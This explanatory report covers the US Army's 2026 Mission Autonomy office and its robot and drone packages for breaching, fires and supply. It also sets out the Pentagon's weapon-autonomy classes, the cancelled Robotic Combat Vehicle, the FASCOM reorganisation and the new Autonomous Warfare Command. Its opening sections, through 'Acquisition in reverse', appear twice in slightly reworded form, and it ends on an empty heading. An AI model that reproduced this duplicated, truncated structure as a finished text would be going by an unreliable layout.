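# Military autonomy packages for combat engineering, fires and logistics: how they work, who commands them and what rules apply

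## What is an autonomy package, and why start with engineering, fires and supply?

An autonomy package is a set of drones, ground robots, payloads and control software that an army delivers together for one mission, such as clearing a path through a minefield. On 27 February 2026 the US Army activated the Capability Program Executive for Mission Autonomy, an office at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, set up to assemble such packages. Its head, Brig. Gen. Anthony Gibbs, told a trade conference a few months later that the office would supply "packages of capability" that a commander can task "much like he or she would a manned formation" (Breaking Defense, *Army's autonomy office looks beyond drone, robot platforms to 'packages of capability'*).

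An autonomy package should be able to take orders at the same level as a crewed unit. An officer who wants an engineer platoon to open a lane gives its leader a place, a time and a purpose, and leaves details such as each vehicle's route to the platoon.

The U.S. Army's *CPE Mission Autonomy Overview* (2026), a set of briefing slides from the week of the activation, roughly outlines what the packages contain. The breaching package has air and ground scouts that look for mines and ambushes, and "remotely delivered line charges", which are long strings of explosive that clear a path across a minefield when they go off. "Fires" is the army term for artillery, rockets and missiles and the process of directing them at targets. In the fires package, drones and ground robots find targets and pass the data to the software gunners use to manage their missions. The supply package includes self-driving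 convoys, heavy-lift drones and uncrewed boats for trips between islands.

*The Army Is Building Its Autonomy Enterprise From the Integration Up*, in Inside Unmanned Systems, reports that Gibbs regards the control architecture that ties all this together as the whole product and the vehicles as replaceable. He wants companies to build to open software interfaces so that the Army can add a new robot or payload in weeks or days. The Army's own slides show a "Buy Items" branch responsible for platforms and payloads, and by July the office was choosing robot vendors, so Breaking Defense went too far in concluding from Gibbs's approach that the office will not acquire machines at all.

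### Remote operation, self-driving and mission autonomy

Take a wheeled robot that has to carry a line charge to the edge of a minefield two kilometres away.

Under remote operation, a soldier steers the robot the whole way over a data link, watching through its cameras. The robot makes few or no decisions itself. Each robot occupies one soldier, and if the link drops, the robot is stuck.

A soldier directs a self-driving robot by marking a destination on a map, and the onboard software finds a way around trees and ditches. The soldier doesn't have to steer, but during a breach somebody still has to send a drone ahead to look for mines, arrange smoke, decide when to start and send a second robot if a shell hits the first.

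Mission autonomy is software that does this coordinating work for several machines at once. The commander states an intent, meaning the purpose and desired result of the operation, such as opening a lane at a given spot before dawn so that the tank company can pass. The software turns that into a plan, assigns scouting to one machine and the explosive charge to another, starts them in the right order, and reassigns the jobs if a robot is lost or the enemy moves. Gibbs introduced his description of this capability with "When realized", so it is a goal, and the Army does not yet field it.

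The Army has been funding the middle step for some time. In August 2025 it awarded about $15.5 million to three companies to put commercial self-driving software on light infantry vehicles it already owned, according to the Army's own report, *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy* (John, 2025). One of the three, Overland AI, had earlier fitted its software to a small transport robot that soldiers originally steered with a wired hand remote, and ran it in a breaching experiment with an engineer brigade. The company called the trial a success in its account, published in Defense and Munitions.

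The reliability of that middle step matters because a plan for five robots is of little use if they cannot cross the field. After the Army assessed off-road driving software in June 2024, one official concluded that "industry is nowhere near where people think", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025). Mike Rose, the new office's chief technology officer, holds that the question of developing the technology is now largely settled and that the remaining problem is moving from demonstrations to fielded formations. The technology progressed quickly in the two years between these judgments, but neither man supported his with published figures.

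### Who selects the target

A robot may drive itself across a field but carry a machine gun that only a soldier can aim and fire. US policy therefore classifies weapons by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not by the machine's sophistication. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines the classes. The everyday phrases about a "loop" come from outside the directive, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches them to the directive's classes.

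A **semi-autonomous weapon** engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, an arrangement called "human in the loop". Software may still find, track and prioritize possible targets, time the shot and steer the missile to its target. A "fire and forget" missile is semi-autonomous if a person chose its target.

Once activated, an **autonomous weapon system** can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. People call this "human out of the loop" or full autonomy.

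An **operator-supervised autonomous weapon** also selects and engages targets on its own, but its operator can step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. This arrangement is called "human on the loop". The Congressional Research Service contrasts these weapons with autonomous ones, while the directive's glossary classes them as a kind of autonomous weapon. The glossary's classification is more accurate, because a supervised weapon doesn't need permission to fire and will do so unless the operator intervenes.

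The phrase "specific target group" separates the first two classes. It covers a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model. An operator who picks out four tanks on a screen and releases a weapon against them is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon. An operator who sends the same weapon to attack any tank of a certain model in a given valley is using an autonomous one, even though a person gave the order in both cases. The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles.

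### The order of priorities

Almost every branch of the Army has some use for robots, and Gibbs admitted that choosing among them was "a big challenge". The Army's training and doctrine command is helping the office compare the branches' needs.

Breaching came first. It means opening a lane through mines, wire, ditches or other obstacles, usually under enemy observation and fire, and the combat engineers who do it go ahead of the assault. *The US Army goes into the breach* (Sampson, 2026) describes it as one of the Army's most deadly missions. Gibbs has described robots that would scout the obstacle, lay smoke and cue the suppressive fire that keeps defenders under cover, all in support of a fully autonomous breach. At the activation he said, "We envision a future where these operations could be done without the humans", but he also said the aim is to empower soldiers, not replace them (John,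 2026, *U.S. Army Activates CPE Mission Autonomy*).

Fires came second because much of the software already exists. Automatic target recognition detects and classifies possible targets in sensor data. Other programs prepare the call for fire, an observer's formatted request for artillery on a target. The Army has demonstrated both for years. "Those technologies are mature," Gibbs said, "they're just cross-cutting. No one owns them." His office now claims ownership of them and plans to start by connecting systems the Army has already bought.

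The third priority is supply, together with casualty evacuation, which means moving wounded soldiers by whatever transport is available. In Iraq and Afghanistan the Army could usually move people and stores when it needed to. Gibbs no longer thinks it can: "If you move exposed, you're going to be targeted." Defense Daily's *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks* reports that a unit should have the first self-driving supply truck prototypes by the middle of fiscal year 2027. For moving the wounded, Gibbs said a robot may not be the preferred answer, but commanders need some option when a helicopter cannot get in. Robots could also save labour, because carrying one casualty can take four other soldiers, as an Army officer pointed out at a trial of supply robots in Hawaii (MeriTalk, *Army Plans Up to 6 Autonomous Resupply Agreements*).

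The danger of a job is a reason to want a machine for it, but doesn't show that a machine can do it. In his Detroit remarks, Gibbs described only the fires software as mature, so the most dangerous job came first on the list, ahead of the one with the readiest technology. Reconnaissance and keeping watch over advancing troops are still at the research stage, though Gibbs said they could move up later.

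### What came before

The Army has planned for robotic vehicles more than once. Future Combat Systems, its plan in the 2000s for a networked family of crewed and uncrewed vehicles, was cancelled in 2009. In *Army Chief Wants Robotic Vehicles, AI for Future Battles* (2018), Gen. Mark Milley, then the Army's chief of staff, conceded the program's failures but predicted robotic ground vehicles within 10 to 15 years. He imagined a commander weighing the mission, the enemy and the terrain before deciding whether to attack "Hill 101" with robots or with people, which is very nearly what Gibbs's office now promises.

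The next big attempt was the Robotic Combat Vehicle, which began in 2019. The Army wanted three versions: a light one of up to 10 tons that it was willing to lose, a medium one of 10 to 20 tons, and a heavy one of 20 to 30 tons with a gun powerful enough to destroy any known enemy armoured vehicle. They would scout ahead of crewed vehicles and guard their flanks, with operators riding in the crewed vehicles behind. By 2023 the Army had narrowed its effort to the light version, and in March 2024 it switched to a single vehicle on a common chassis. Companies complained to reporters that the Army was trying to "cobble together its own robot piece by piece", with no clear plan for the payloads, radios and network gear. They also thought it was too committed to its in-house driving software, and Army officials agreed that the software was not yet good enough.

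In early March 2025 the industry heard that Textron Systems had won the competition with its Ripsaw 3, but the contract never followed. Breaking Defense's *Army to cancel planned Robotic Combat Vehicle award, pause howitzer competition* reported that a general had told his staff by email on 1 May that the programme would stop development. Army sources told the outlet that the vehicle was too expensive, at "almost $3 million per copy", and that the Army wanted to draw on several vendors instead of one. The vehicle had also been put on a list of cuts during a budget exercise. A year later, Gibbs also stressed that cheap first-person-view drones, which carry warheads and which a pilot steers into the target using a camera feed, had changed what an expensive ground vehicle could survive. The Army turned towards "attritable" machines, which are cheap enough that it can accept losing them in combat.

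Sen. Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, told the Army secretary that the decision was "terribly unfair and a real mistake", according to Defense Daily's *Collins Slams Army's Decision To Cancel Robotic Combat Vehicle*. By August 2025 the Army had a successor effort capped at $650,000 per vehicle, less than a quarter of the price that had led it to cancel the first, according to *From RCV to UGCRV the Army Resets Its Unmanned Ground Strategy* by the conference organiser IDGA.

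Gibbs blames the problems of these years less on any one vehicle than on how the Army divided the work. Two procurement offices handled ground robots, two handled aircraft and several more handled command software, each writing requirements for its own product. "What's missing in all of that is the integration rules," he said. The units that received the products had to make them work together. In practice, each robot needed its own operator, and the robots had no shared network or common controls. A unit in that position has more equipment to look after but cannot use it as a formation. The office's first principle is therefore to deliver complete packages, so that "the integration burden is not on the unit itself".

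### Acquisition in reverse

To get complete packages, the office describes a battlefield problem and asks companies for a whole solution, an approach Gibbs calls "acquisition in reverse". An American weapons programme normally begins with an operational requirement. Officials derive a detailed performance specification from it, often with hundreds of items, and a company then builds something to meet that specification. The office instead writes the formal requirement while it seeks solutions, working with the soldiers who will use the equipment, so that the paperwork for fielding and maintaining a system is ready when it finds a good one.

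Breaching was among the first trials of the method. The office began with a request for information, reported in Defense Daily's *Army Exploring New Effort To Rapidly Deliver Ground Robots For Breaching, Resupply*, asking what companies could already deliver quickly as prototypes. In the solicitation that followed, it described what a breaching team faces and asked for a package to deal with it. An older solicitation might have specified a vehicle able to climb a 15-inch step at a given speed. The office's own teams also worked with units on what would count as success.

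On 8 July 2026 the Army chose Caterpillar, Forterra, IDV USA and Overland AI for its Engineer Autonomous Breaching Capability. Their proposals range from autonomous commercial earthmoving-type equipment to purpose-built robots, according to John (2026), *U.S. Army selects four contractors for Engineer Autonomous Breaching Capability*.

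## What is an autonomy package, and why start with engineering, fires and supply?

An autonomy package is a set of drones, ground robots, payloads and control software that an army delivers together for one mission, such as clearing a path through a minefield. On 27 February 2026 the US Army activated an office to assemble such packages, the Capability Program Executive for Mission Autonomy, at Fort Belvoir in Virginia. A few months later its head, Brig. Gen. Anthony Gibbs, told a trade conference in Detroit that the office would supply "packages of capability" that a commander can task "much like he or she would a manned formation", according to Breaking Defense's *Army's autonomy office looks beyond drone, robot platforms to 'packages of capability'*.

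An autonomy package should be able to take orders at the same level as a crewed unit. An officer who wants an engineer platoon to open a lane gives it a place, a time and a purpose, and the platoon leader works out the rest, including where each driver should turn.

The U.S. Army's *CPE Mission Autonomy Overview* (2026), a set of briefing slides from the week of the activation, gives a rough inventory. For breaching, it lists air and ground scouts that look for mines and ambushes, and "remotely delivered line charges", which are long strings of explosive that clear a path through a minefield when they go off. For fires (the army term for artillery, rockets and missiles and the process of directing them at targets), it lists drones and ground robots that find targets and pass the data to the software gunners use to manage their missions. The supply package includes self-driving convoys, heavy-lift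 drones and uncrewed boats for short trips between islands.

Gibbs explains in *The Army Is Building Its Autonomy Enterprise From the Integration Up* (Inside Unmanned Systems) that he regards the control architecture that ties all this together as the whole product and the vehicles as replaceable. He wants companies to build to open software interfaces so that the Army can add a new robot or payload in weeks or days. The office still has a role in acquiring machines, although Breaking Defense took Gibbs's approach to mean that it would not acquire any. The Army's slides show a "Buy Items" branch responsible for platforms and payloads, and by July the office was choosing robot vendors.

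### Remote operation, self-driving and mission autonomy

Take a wheeled robot that has to carry a line charge to the edge of a minefield two kilometres away.

Under remote operation, a soldier steers the robot the whole way over a data link, watching through its cameras. The robot makes few or no decisions itself, so each one needs its own operator. If the link drops, the robot is stuck.

A soldier using a self-driving robot marks a destination on a map, and the onboard software finds a route around trees and ditches. The soldier doesn't have to steer, but to breach a minefield, someone still has to send a drone ahead to look for the mines, arrange smoke, decide when to start and send a second robot if a shell hits the first.

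Mission autonomy is software that does this coordinating work for several machines at once. The commander states an intent, meaning the operation's purpose and desired result, such as "open a lane here before dawn so that the tank company can pass." The software turns that into a plan, assigns the scouting to one machine and the charge to another, starts them in the right order, and reassigns the jobs when a robot is out of action or the enemy moves. Gibbs began his description of this capability with "When realized", so it is a goal and is not yet available to units.

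The Army has been funding the middle step for some time. In August 2025 it awarded three companies about $15.5 million to put commercial self-driving software on light infantry vehicles it already owned, according to the Army's own report, *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy* (John, 2025). One of the three, Overland AI, has also put its software on a small transport robot that soldiers originally steered with a wired hand remote, and used it in a breaching experiment with an engineer brigade. The company called the trial a success in an account published by Defense and Munitions.

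That middle step has to be reliable, because a plan for five robots is of little use if they cannot cross the field. *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) quotes one official who concluded, after an Army assessment of off-road driving software in June 2024, that "industry is nowhere near where people think". Mike Rose, the new office's chief technology officer, holds that the technology is now largely developed and that the remaining problem is getting from demonstrations to fielded formations. Two years of development between the two judgments may explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

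### Who selects the target

A robot that drives itself across a field may carry a machine gun that only a soldier can aim and fire. US policy therefore classifies weapons by the operator's part in selecting and engaging targets, not by how sophisticated the machine is. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines the classes. Everyday phrases such as "human in the loop" come from outside the directive, but the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches them to the directive's classes.

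A semi-autonomous weapon, or one with a "human in the loop", engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Software may still find and track possible targets, prioritize them, time the shot and steer the missile to the target. A "fire and forget" missile is semi-autonomous as long as a person chose its target.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. People call this "human out of the loop" or full autonomy.

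An operator-supervised autonomous weapon, or "human on the loop" system, also selects and engages targets on its own, but its operator can end an engagement before the weapon does unacceptable damage. The Congressional Research Service contrasts it with autonomous weapons, while the directive's glossary classes it as one of them. The glossary's classification is more accurate, since a supervised weapon fires without needing the operator's approval.

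Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets an operator has selected, either individually or as a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank is too broad to count as a specific target group. An operator who picks out four tanks on a screen and releases a weapon against them is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon. If the operator instead sends the same weapon to attack any tank of that model in a given valley, the weapon is autonomous, even though a person gave the order both times. The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles.

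### The order of priorities

Almost every branch of the Army has some use for robots, and Gibbs said choosing among them was "a big challenge". The Army's training and doctrine command is helping the office compare the branches' needs.

The first task was breaching, which means opening a lane through mines, wire, ditches or other obstacles, usually under enemy observation and fire. The combat engineers who do this go ahead of the assault, and *The US Army goes into the breach* (Sampson, 2026) describes it as one of the Army's most deadly missions. Gibbs has described robots that would support a fully autonomous breach by scouting the obstacle, laying smoke and cueing suppressive fire to keep defenders under cover. "We envision a future where these operations could be done without the humans", he said at the activation. *U.S. Army Activates CPE Mission Autonomy* (John, 2026) also reports his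 assurance there that the aim is to empower soldiers, not to replace them.

Fires came second because much of the software already exists. Automatic target recognition detects and classifies possible targets in sensor data. Other programs prepare the call for fire, the formatted request an observer uses to ask for artillery on a target. Developers have demonstrated both for years. "Those technologies are mature," Gibbs said, "they're just cross-cutting. No one owns them." His office now claims ownership of them and plans to start by connecting systems the Army already has.

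The third priority is supply, together with casualty evacuation, which means moving wounded soldiers by whatever transport is available. In Iraq and Afghanistan the Army could usually count on being able to move people and stores. Gibbs thinks it no longer can: "If you move exposed, you're going to be targeted." Defense Daily's *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks* reports that a unit is due to receive the first self-driving supply truck prototypes by the middle of fiscal year 2027. Gibbs was more cautious about evacuating the wounded by robot, saying it may not be the preferred answer but the Army needs some option when a helicopter cannot get in. Robots could also save labour, since carrying one casualty can take four other soldiers, as an Army officer said at a trial of supply robots in Hawaii, according to MeriTalk's *Army Plans Up to 6 Autonomous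 Resupply Agreements*.

The most dangerous job ranked first on the list, even though the fires software was the only software Gibbs called mature in his Detroit remarks. The danger of a job is a reason to want a machine for it, but doesn't show that a machine can do it. Reconnaissance and keeping watch over advancing troops are still at the research stage, though Gibbs said they could move up later.

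### What came before

The Army has planned for robotic vehicles more than once before. Future Combat Systems, its plan in the 2000s for a networked family of crewed and uncrewed vehicles, was canceled in 2009. In *Army Chief Wants Robotic Vehicles, AI for Future Battles* (2018), Gen. Mark Milley, then the Army's chief of staff, conceded the program's failures and predicted robotic ground vehicles within 10 to 15 years. He imagined a commander weighing the mission, the enemy and the terrain, then deciding whether to attack "Hill 101" with robots or people, which is very close to what Gibbs's office now promises.

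The next big attempt was the Robotic Combat Vehicle, which began in 2019. The Army wanted three versions: a light one of up to 10 tons that it was willing to lose, a medium one of 10 to 20 tons, and a heavy one of 20 to 30 tons with guns able to defeat any known enemy armoured vehicle. They were to scout ahead of crewed vehicles and guard their flanks, with operators riding in the crewed vehicles. By 2023 the Army had narrowed its effort to the light version, and in March 2024 it switched to a single vehicle on a common chassis. Companies complained that the Army was trying to "cobble together its own robot piece by piece", with no clear plan for the payloads and network gear. They also thought it too attached to its in-house driving software, which Army officials conceded was not yet good enough.

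In early March 2025 the industry heard that Textron Systems had won the competition with its Ripsaw 3, but the Army never awarded the contract. Breaking Defense's *Army to cancel planned Robotic Combat Vehicle award, pause howitzer competition* reported that a general had told his staff by email on 1 May that the programme would stop development. An Army source told the outlet that the vehicle cost too much, at "almost $3 million per copy", and that the Army wanted to draw on several vendors instead of one. The vehicle was also on a list of cuts drawn up during a budget exercise. A year later, Gibbs also emphasised survival. Expensive ground vehicles had become harder to protect from cheap drones with warheads, which a pilot flies into the target by watching through the drone's camera. The Army turned towards "attritable" machines, which are cheap enough that it can accept losing them in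 combat.

Sen. Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, told the Army secretary that cancelling the Robotic Combat Vehicle was "terribly unfair and a real mistake", according to Defense Daily's *Collins Slams Army's Decision To Cancel Robotic Combat Vehicle*. By August 2025 the Army had a successor effort with a cap of $650,000 per vehicle, according to IDGA's *From RCV to UGCRV the Army Resets Its Unmanned Ground Strategy*. That cap is less than a quarter of the earlier vehicle's price, which had contributed to the cancellation.

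Gibbs blames the problems of these years on how the Army divided the work more than on any one vehicle. Two procurement offices handled ground robots, two handled aircraft and several more handled command software, with requirements that described very specific platforms. "What's missing in all of that is the integration rules," he said. The units that received the products had to make them work together. In practice, each robot needed its own operator, and the robots had no shared network or common controls. Units therefore had more equipment to look after but could not use it as a formation. The office's first principle is now to deliver complete packages so that "the integration burden is not on the unit itself".

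### Acquisition in reverse

To get complete packages, the office describes a battlefield problem and asks companies for a whole solution, an approach Gibbs calls "acquisition in reverse". An American weapons programme normally begins with an operational requirement, from which officials derive a detailed performance specification, often with hundreds of items, and a company then builds something that meets it. The office still writes a formal requirement, but it does so while seeking solutions and works with the soldiers who will use the equipment, so that the paperwork for fielding and maintaining a system is ready when it finds a good one.

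Breaching was among the first tasks on which the office tried this method. It began with a request for information, reported in Defense Daily's *Army Exploring New Effort To Rapidly Deliver Ground Robots For Breaching, Resupply*, that asked what companies could already deliver quickly as prototypes. It then issued a solicitation that described what a breaching team faces and asked for a package to deal with it. Under the older approach, the solicitation might have required a vehicle able to climb a 15-inch step at a given speed. Meanwhile, the office's own mission teams worked with units to define success.

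On 8 July 2026 the Army announced that it had chosen Caterpillar, Forterra, IDV USA and Overland AI for its Engineer Autonomous Breaching Capability. *U.S. Army selects four contractors for Engineer Autonomous Breaching Capability* (John, 2026) describes proposals ranging from autonomous commercial equipment to purpose-built robots. A tight specification would probably have ruled out such a range. Forterra (2026) promises a system that covers the whole job, from reconnaissance and planning through clearance to proofing (checking that the lane is clear) and marking. A unit will test the systems in early 2027, and the Army will use its soldiers' feedback in deciding what to produce. Officials "have yet to determine" whether to narrow the field before or after that test, according to a spokesperson quoted in *Army selects four companies for new autonomous breaching program* (Breaking Defense,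 2026).

The Army now asks for end-to-end solutions, which carry a risk it once pointed out itself. When companies criticized the piecemeal design of the Robotic Combat Vehicle, the Army replied that it was spreading its risks, because a single end-to-end solution could tie it to an unsuitable system. Keeping four vendors in the competition and insisting on open interfaces should limit that risk, provided the interfaces stay open after a vendor wins.

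### "Is this just another reset?"

In Detroit, an audience member who had worked on Army robotics for several years, and had "gone around the circle" of experiments with the service a number of times, asked Gibbs whether this was just another reset. According to a paraphrase of his reply in Inside Unmanned Systems, the technology, the way of buying it and the urgency are all different this time. Gibbs had cited $49 billion of venture capital that went into defence and dual-use technology in 2025, double the figure for 2023. The argument is that capable machines now exist in quantity and the Army's difficulty is fielding them.

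The investment is good evidence that companies have machines to sell. But the Army stopped the Robotic Combat Vehicle even though the programme had a machine and a winning bidder. Cost, survivability and growing requirements stalled the earlier programmes, and investors can do little about growing requirements. Buying in reverse might help with that, because it delays setting the final requirement until there is hardware to examine. The office has not yet used this approach to bring a breaching system to a production decision, and Gibbs told the same audience that he was still building the organisation that would have to do so.

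## How is the US Army organising drones and ground robots into units?

The procurement office Gibbs runs can buy robots and connect them with software, but it does not command combat units or decide how many soldiers they have. In October 2026 the Army's leaders ordered work on units built around robots, a day after the Pentagon announced plans for a separate command for autonomous warfare. The two sets of orders have not yet been reconciled.

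### Three mission teams and their divisions

The office has three mission teams, each working with one division (several brigades, usually with more than 10,000 soldiers in total). According to U.S. Army slides from February, the manoeuvre team works with the 1st Cavalry Division. The team's tasks are reconnaissance, breaching, laying obstacles in the enemy's path and screening (watching the edges of a force to warn of attacks).

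The team for fires and command and control works with the 4th Infantry Division on identifying targets, electronic warfare (including jamming enemy signals), automating the call for fire, and "hunter-killer" operations, in which one drone finds a target and a loitering munition strikes it. A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that can wait overhead before striking. The sustainment and protection team works with the 25th Infantry Division on resupply, casualty evacuation, surveillance and guarding fixed sites, for which the slides propose robotic sentries and small tethered drones.

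Each team works out what its kind of formation needs, ranks the possible uses, looks for suitable technology and tests it. Experiments start with units the Army has picked to try new equipment during normal training and deployments. The experiments then move to the combat training centres, where whole brigades fight mock battles against a practised opponent.

The office's standing partnership with the 1st Cavalry Division gives it regular access to soldiers who would use the equipment, but the equipment may end up tailored to that division's habits. The office's top priority is to supply three types of brigade: armoured, Stryker (which ride in wheeled armoured vehicles) and mobile (light infantry in small trucks). The 1st Cavalry Division fights with tanks, so a breaching package that works there may need changes before a mobile brigade can use it.

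### Common control and the network

All three teams are supposed to use the same control software, open interfaces and radio network. The shared software could let a soldier direct a drone and a ground robot from different makers through one set of controls. Gibbs wants open interfaces, but some parts may remain proprietary because the slides describe only a "selective" version of the Army's open-systems approach.

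The network, called a "Robotic Smart Routing Network" in the slides, would connect to the Army's new command software. The slides do not explain the routing, but such networks usually pass data along whichever link still works. A drone overhead could then relay orders to a robot behind a hill. The office also wants to send software updates to units in the field. It lists electrical power, radio spectrum, bandwidth, cyber attack and electronic warfare among the problems it still has to address.

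An earlier trial showed that the need to control robots affects how a unit is organised. In July 2024 a cavalry troop at Fort Cavazos, Texas, ran a platoon with four robotic combat vehicles and two crewed vehicles to control them. The soldiers found they needed a third control vehicle, and took three to the National Training Center that September, according to DVIDS's *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units* (2024). Using three crewed vehicles to control four robots keeps some soldiers out of first contact with the enemy, but it doesn't save much labour.

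In 2025, Shephard Media's *US Army to field first human-machine platoon in two years* reported that the Army nevertheless planned to field the platoon in fiscal year 2027. The February slides list Lt. Col. Jonathan Judy, one of the officers behind that plan, as the Mission Autonomy office's product manager for sustainment and protection.

### The Telle memorandum

On 1 October 2026 Acting Army Secretary Adam Telle signed a memorandum ordering a new headquarters, the Futures and Autonomous Systems Command (FASCOM), and a new procurement chief, the Portfolio Acquisition Executive for Autonomy. According to Military Times, this executive would have sole authority over buying the Army's priority autonomous systems. The year before, the Army had reorganised its weapons buying under six such executives, each responsible for a group of related programmes.

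Telle also told the Army staff's force management office to work out quickly how to fit autonomous systems into at least six existing types of unit: aviation, armour, fires, sustainment, engineer and training. That office shapes how many people and vehicles a unit has, so its work determines whether an engineer company has robots permanently or borrows them for exercises.

The memorandum sets a deadline of fiscal year 2028, which ends on 30 September 2028, for fielding priority systems. These are autonomous fires, combat vehicles, watercraft for resupply, breaching systems, systems for reconnaissance and finding targets, and machines that work alongside crewed vehicles and aircraft. The list differs from the order of priorities Gibbs gave in Detroit. Reconnaissance, which he had placed at the research stage, now has a fielding deadline. The only supply systems listed are watercraft, and casualty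 evacuation is missing.

The breaching schedule is tight because a unit will first test the four companies' prototypes in early 2027, leaving at most about 20 months to fix problems, choose a product and deliver it.

The Army has moved faster when it only had to hand out equipment. In an April 2025 memorandum, the Department of Defense (2025) ordered it to put unmanned systems and "launched effects" into every division by the end of 2026. Launched effects are small drones that soldiers release from an aircraft or a ground vehicle to scout, jam or attack. By late November 2026 the Army had delivered nearly 1,500 launched effects to 11 divisions and three specialised task forces, and planned to start supplying a twelfth division in December, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. The deadline looked achievable, at least for launched effects, but delivery figures don't show whether the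 divisions have changed how they fight.

Two retired soldiers, Col. Dave Rowland and Command Sgt. Maj. Brian Hester, argue that autonomy becomes consequential only when a brigade has enough machines doing enough jobs to change how the whole brigade fights, according to a summary of their analysis in Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026). The same article describes an Army Research Laboratory simulation in which 13 soldiers ran a mixed group of crewed and robotic vehicles and aircraft for two weeks without their mental burden growing. The result is encouraging for a group of that size, but it is limited evidence of how a brigade of several thousand would cope.

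### Drone and robotics specialists

Telle directed the Army's personnel policy chief to add drone and robotics positions to every unit that can use them. Enlisted soldiers can already become 15X tactical unmanned aircraft systems specialists, and warrant officers, the Army's technical experts, can already become 390A robotics technicians.

A permanent position gives a unit a trained person whose main job is the machines, and the Army must train a successor when that person leaves. Without such a position, a commander has to take an engineer or an infantryman off other work. The two careers leave a gap because the enlisted one covers only aircraft. Breaching and overland supply depend heavily on ground robots, which someone below the rank of warrant officer will have to drive, load and repair every day.

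### FASCOM and the corps experiments

On 13 October Gen. Christopher LaNeve, the Army's vice chief and acting chief of staff, said he had chosen the Futures and Concepts Command to become the new headquarters, FASCOM. The Army had activated that command only in February. Defense Daily reported that a three-star general will lead FASCOM, which will take over the work of five other bodies, including the Combat Capabilities Development Command, the Medical Research and Development Command and the 75th Innovation Command.

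"This goes beyond drones," LaNeve said, and promised that FASCOM would develop ways to use autonomy in every part of the Army's work. FASCOM will first develop autonomous capabilities for a corps, a headquarters that directs several divisions. Each corps will test equipment and tactics, and the Army will copy what works. The table combines the experiments listed in Defense Daily and MeriTalk (2026) with the February slides to show which division already works with a mission team on a similar job. A company usually has 100 to 200 soldiers, and a battery is the artillery's equivalent.

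| Headquarters | Autonomous unit or pairing it will test | Division already working on a similar task |
|---|---|---|
| I Corps | Fires battery | 4th Infantry |
| I Corps | Watercraft company | 25th Infantry |
| III Corps | Armoured reconnaissance company | 1st Cavalry |
| V Corps | Breaching company | 1st Cavalry |
| XVIII Airborne Corps | Aerial reconnaissance and surveillance company | 1st Cavalry and 25th Infantry |
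| XVIII Airborne Corps | Aerial lift company | 25th Infantry |
| Eighth Army | Crewed helicopters paired with uncrewed ones | None |

In the helicopter experiment, attack pilots will directly control the sensors on uncrewed aircraft to find targets beyond the horizon. The idea came from the Army's aviation school at Fort Rucker, Alabama, which LaNeve also made the centre for autonomy in drones. He has separately asked FASCOM to design new formations around autonomous long-range fires, protection, tanks, logistics and breaching.

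None of these descriptions gives the number of soldiers or machines in a unit, so an "autonomous breaching company" could have a few dozen people or the full strength of a breaching company today. The experiments also do not follow the mission teams closely. The 1st Cavalry Division belongs to III Corps, but the breaching company goes to V Corps, so the soldiers who know most about the office's breaching work may not be the ones who test the company.

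The experiments also raise the question of which level of command should hold the machines. The Mission Autonomy office is building packages for brigades, while FASCOM is starting with corps. A corps that keeps its breaching robots in one company can lend them to whichever brigade has to cross a minefield, which makes sense while robots are scarce. But that brigade would then have to make its most dangerous attack with a company it seldom trains with.

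### Project Agincourt and the Autonomous Warfare Command

Telle wrote that he was following guidance from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The day before, in a speech at the Marine base at Quantico, Virginia, Hegseth had announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command for the whole military, as Vincent reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The plan had grown since April, when Hegseth told the House Armed Services Committee to expect a "sub-unified command", which MeriTalk's *Hegseth signals new autonomous warfare sub unified command* describes as a headquarters inside a larger combatant command.

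The US Army, Navy and other services recruit, train and equip forces, and combatant commands direct them in operations. Most combatant commands cover a region, such as Europe or the Pacific. The new command would be organised around a type of warfare, as U.S. Cyber Command is. Hegseth also wants it to have "service-like authorities", including its own people, budget and power to buy equipment. U.S. Special Operations Command has had a similar arrangement since 1987.

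Project Agincourt, the effort to set up the command, is named after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen beat a larger, heavily armoured French army. In his memorandum on the project, Hegseth argues that very large numbers of cheap, precise weapons now threaten the expensive ships, aircraft and vehicles the military relies on. The Pentagon wants to increase its stock of autonomous weapons from thousands to millions, according to Military Times' *Recap* (2026).

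Owen West, on leave as head of the Defense Innovation Unit, runs the project with Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL who has led the development of unmanned systems. Williams reported in *Under new management* (2026) that they work through an office for unmanned systems that Hegseth created in the summer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig expects that office to stay small and to influence budgets, testing and priorities, while the services keep most of the money and do most of the buying. In *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), the firm interprets the orders so far as an attempt to fit autonomous systems into the existing services.

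*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports the dates that West and Strasiser set on 30 November for the next steps. They planned to send guidance to the joint force and instruct the services on robotics careers by 4 December, confer with Congress about the command's powers by 31 December, and send the president a candidate for commander by 7 January 2027. The command should have an initial capability by 1 October 2027. Vincent reported these dates on 2 December, before any of them had passed. Hegseth's September memorandum had also required a plan by 30 October for command relationships and the forces each service would contribute, but Vincent does not say whether the Pentagon finished it.

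### What Congress has to decide

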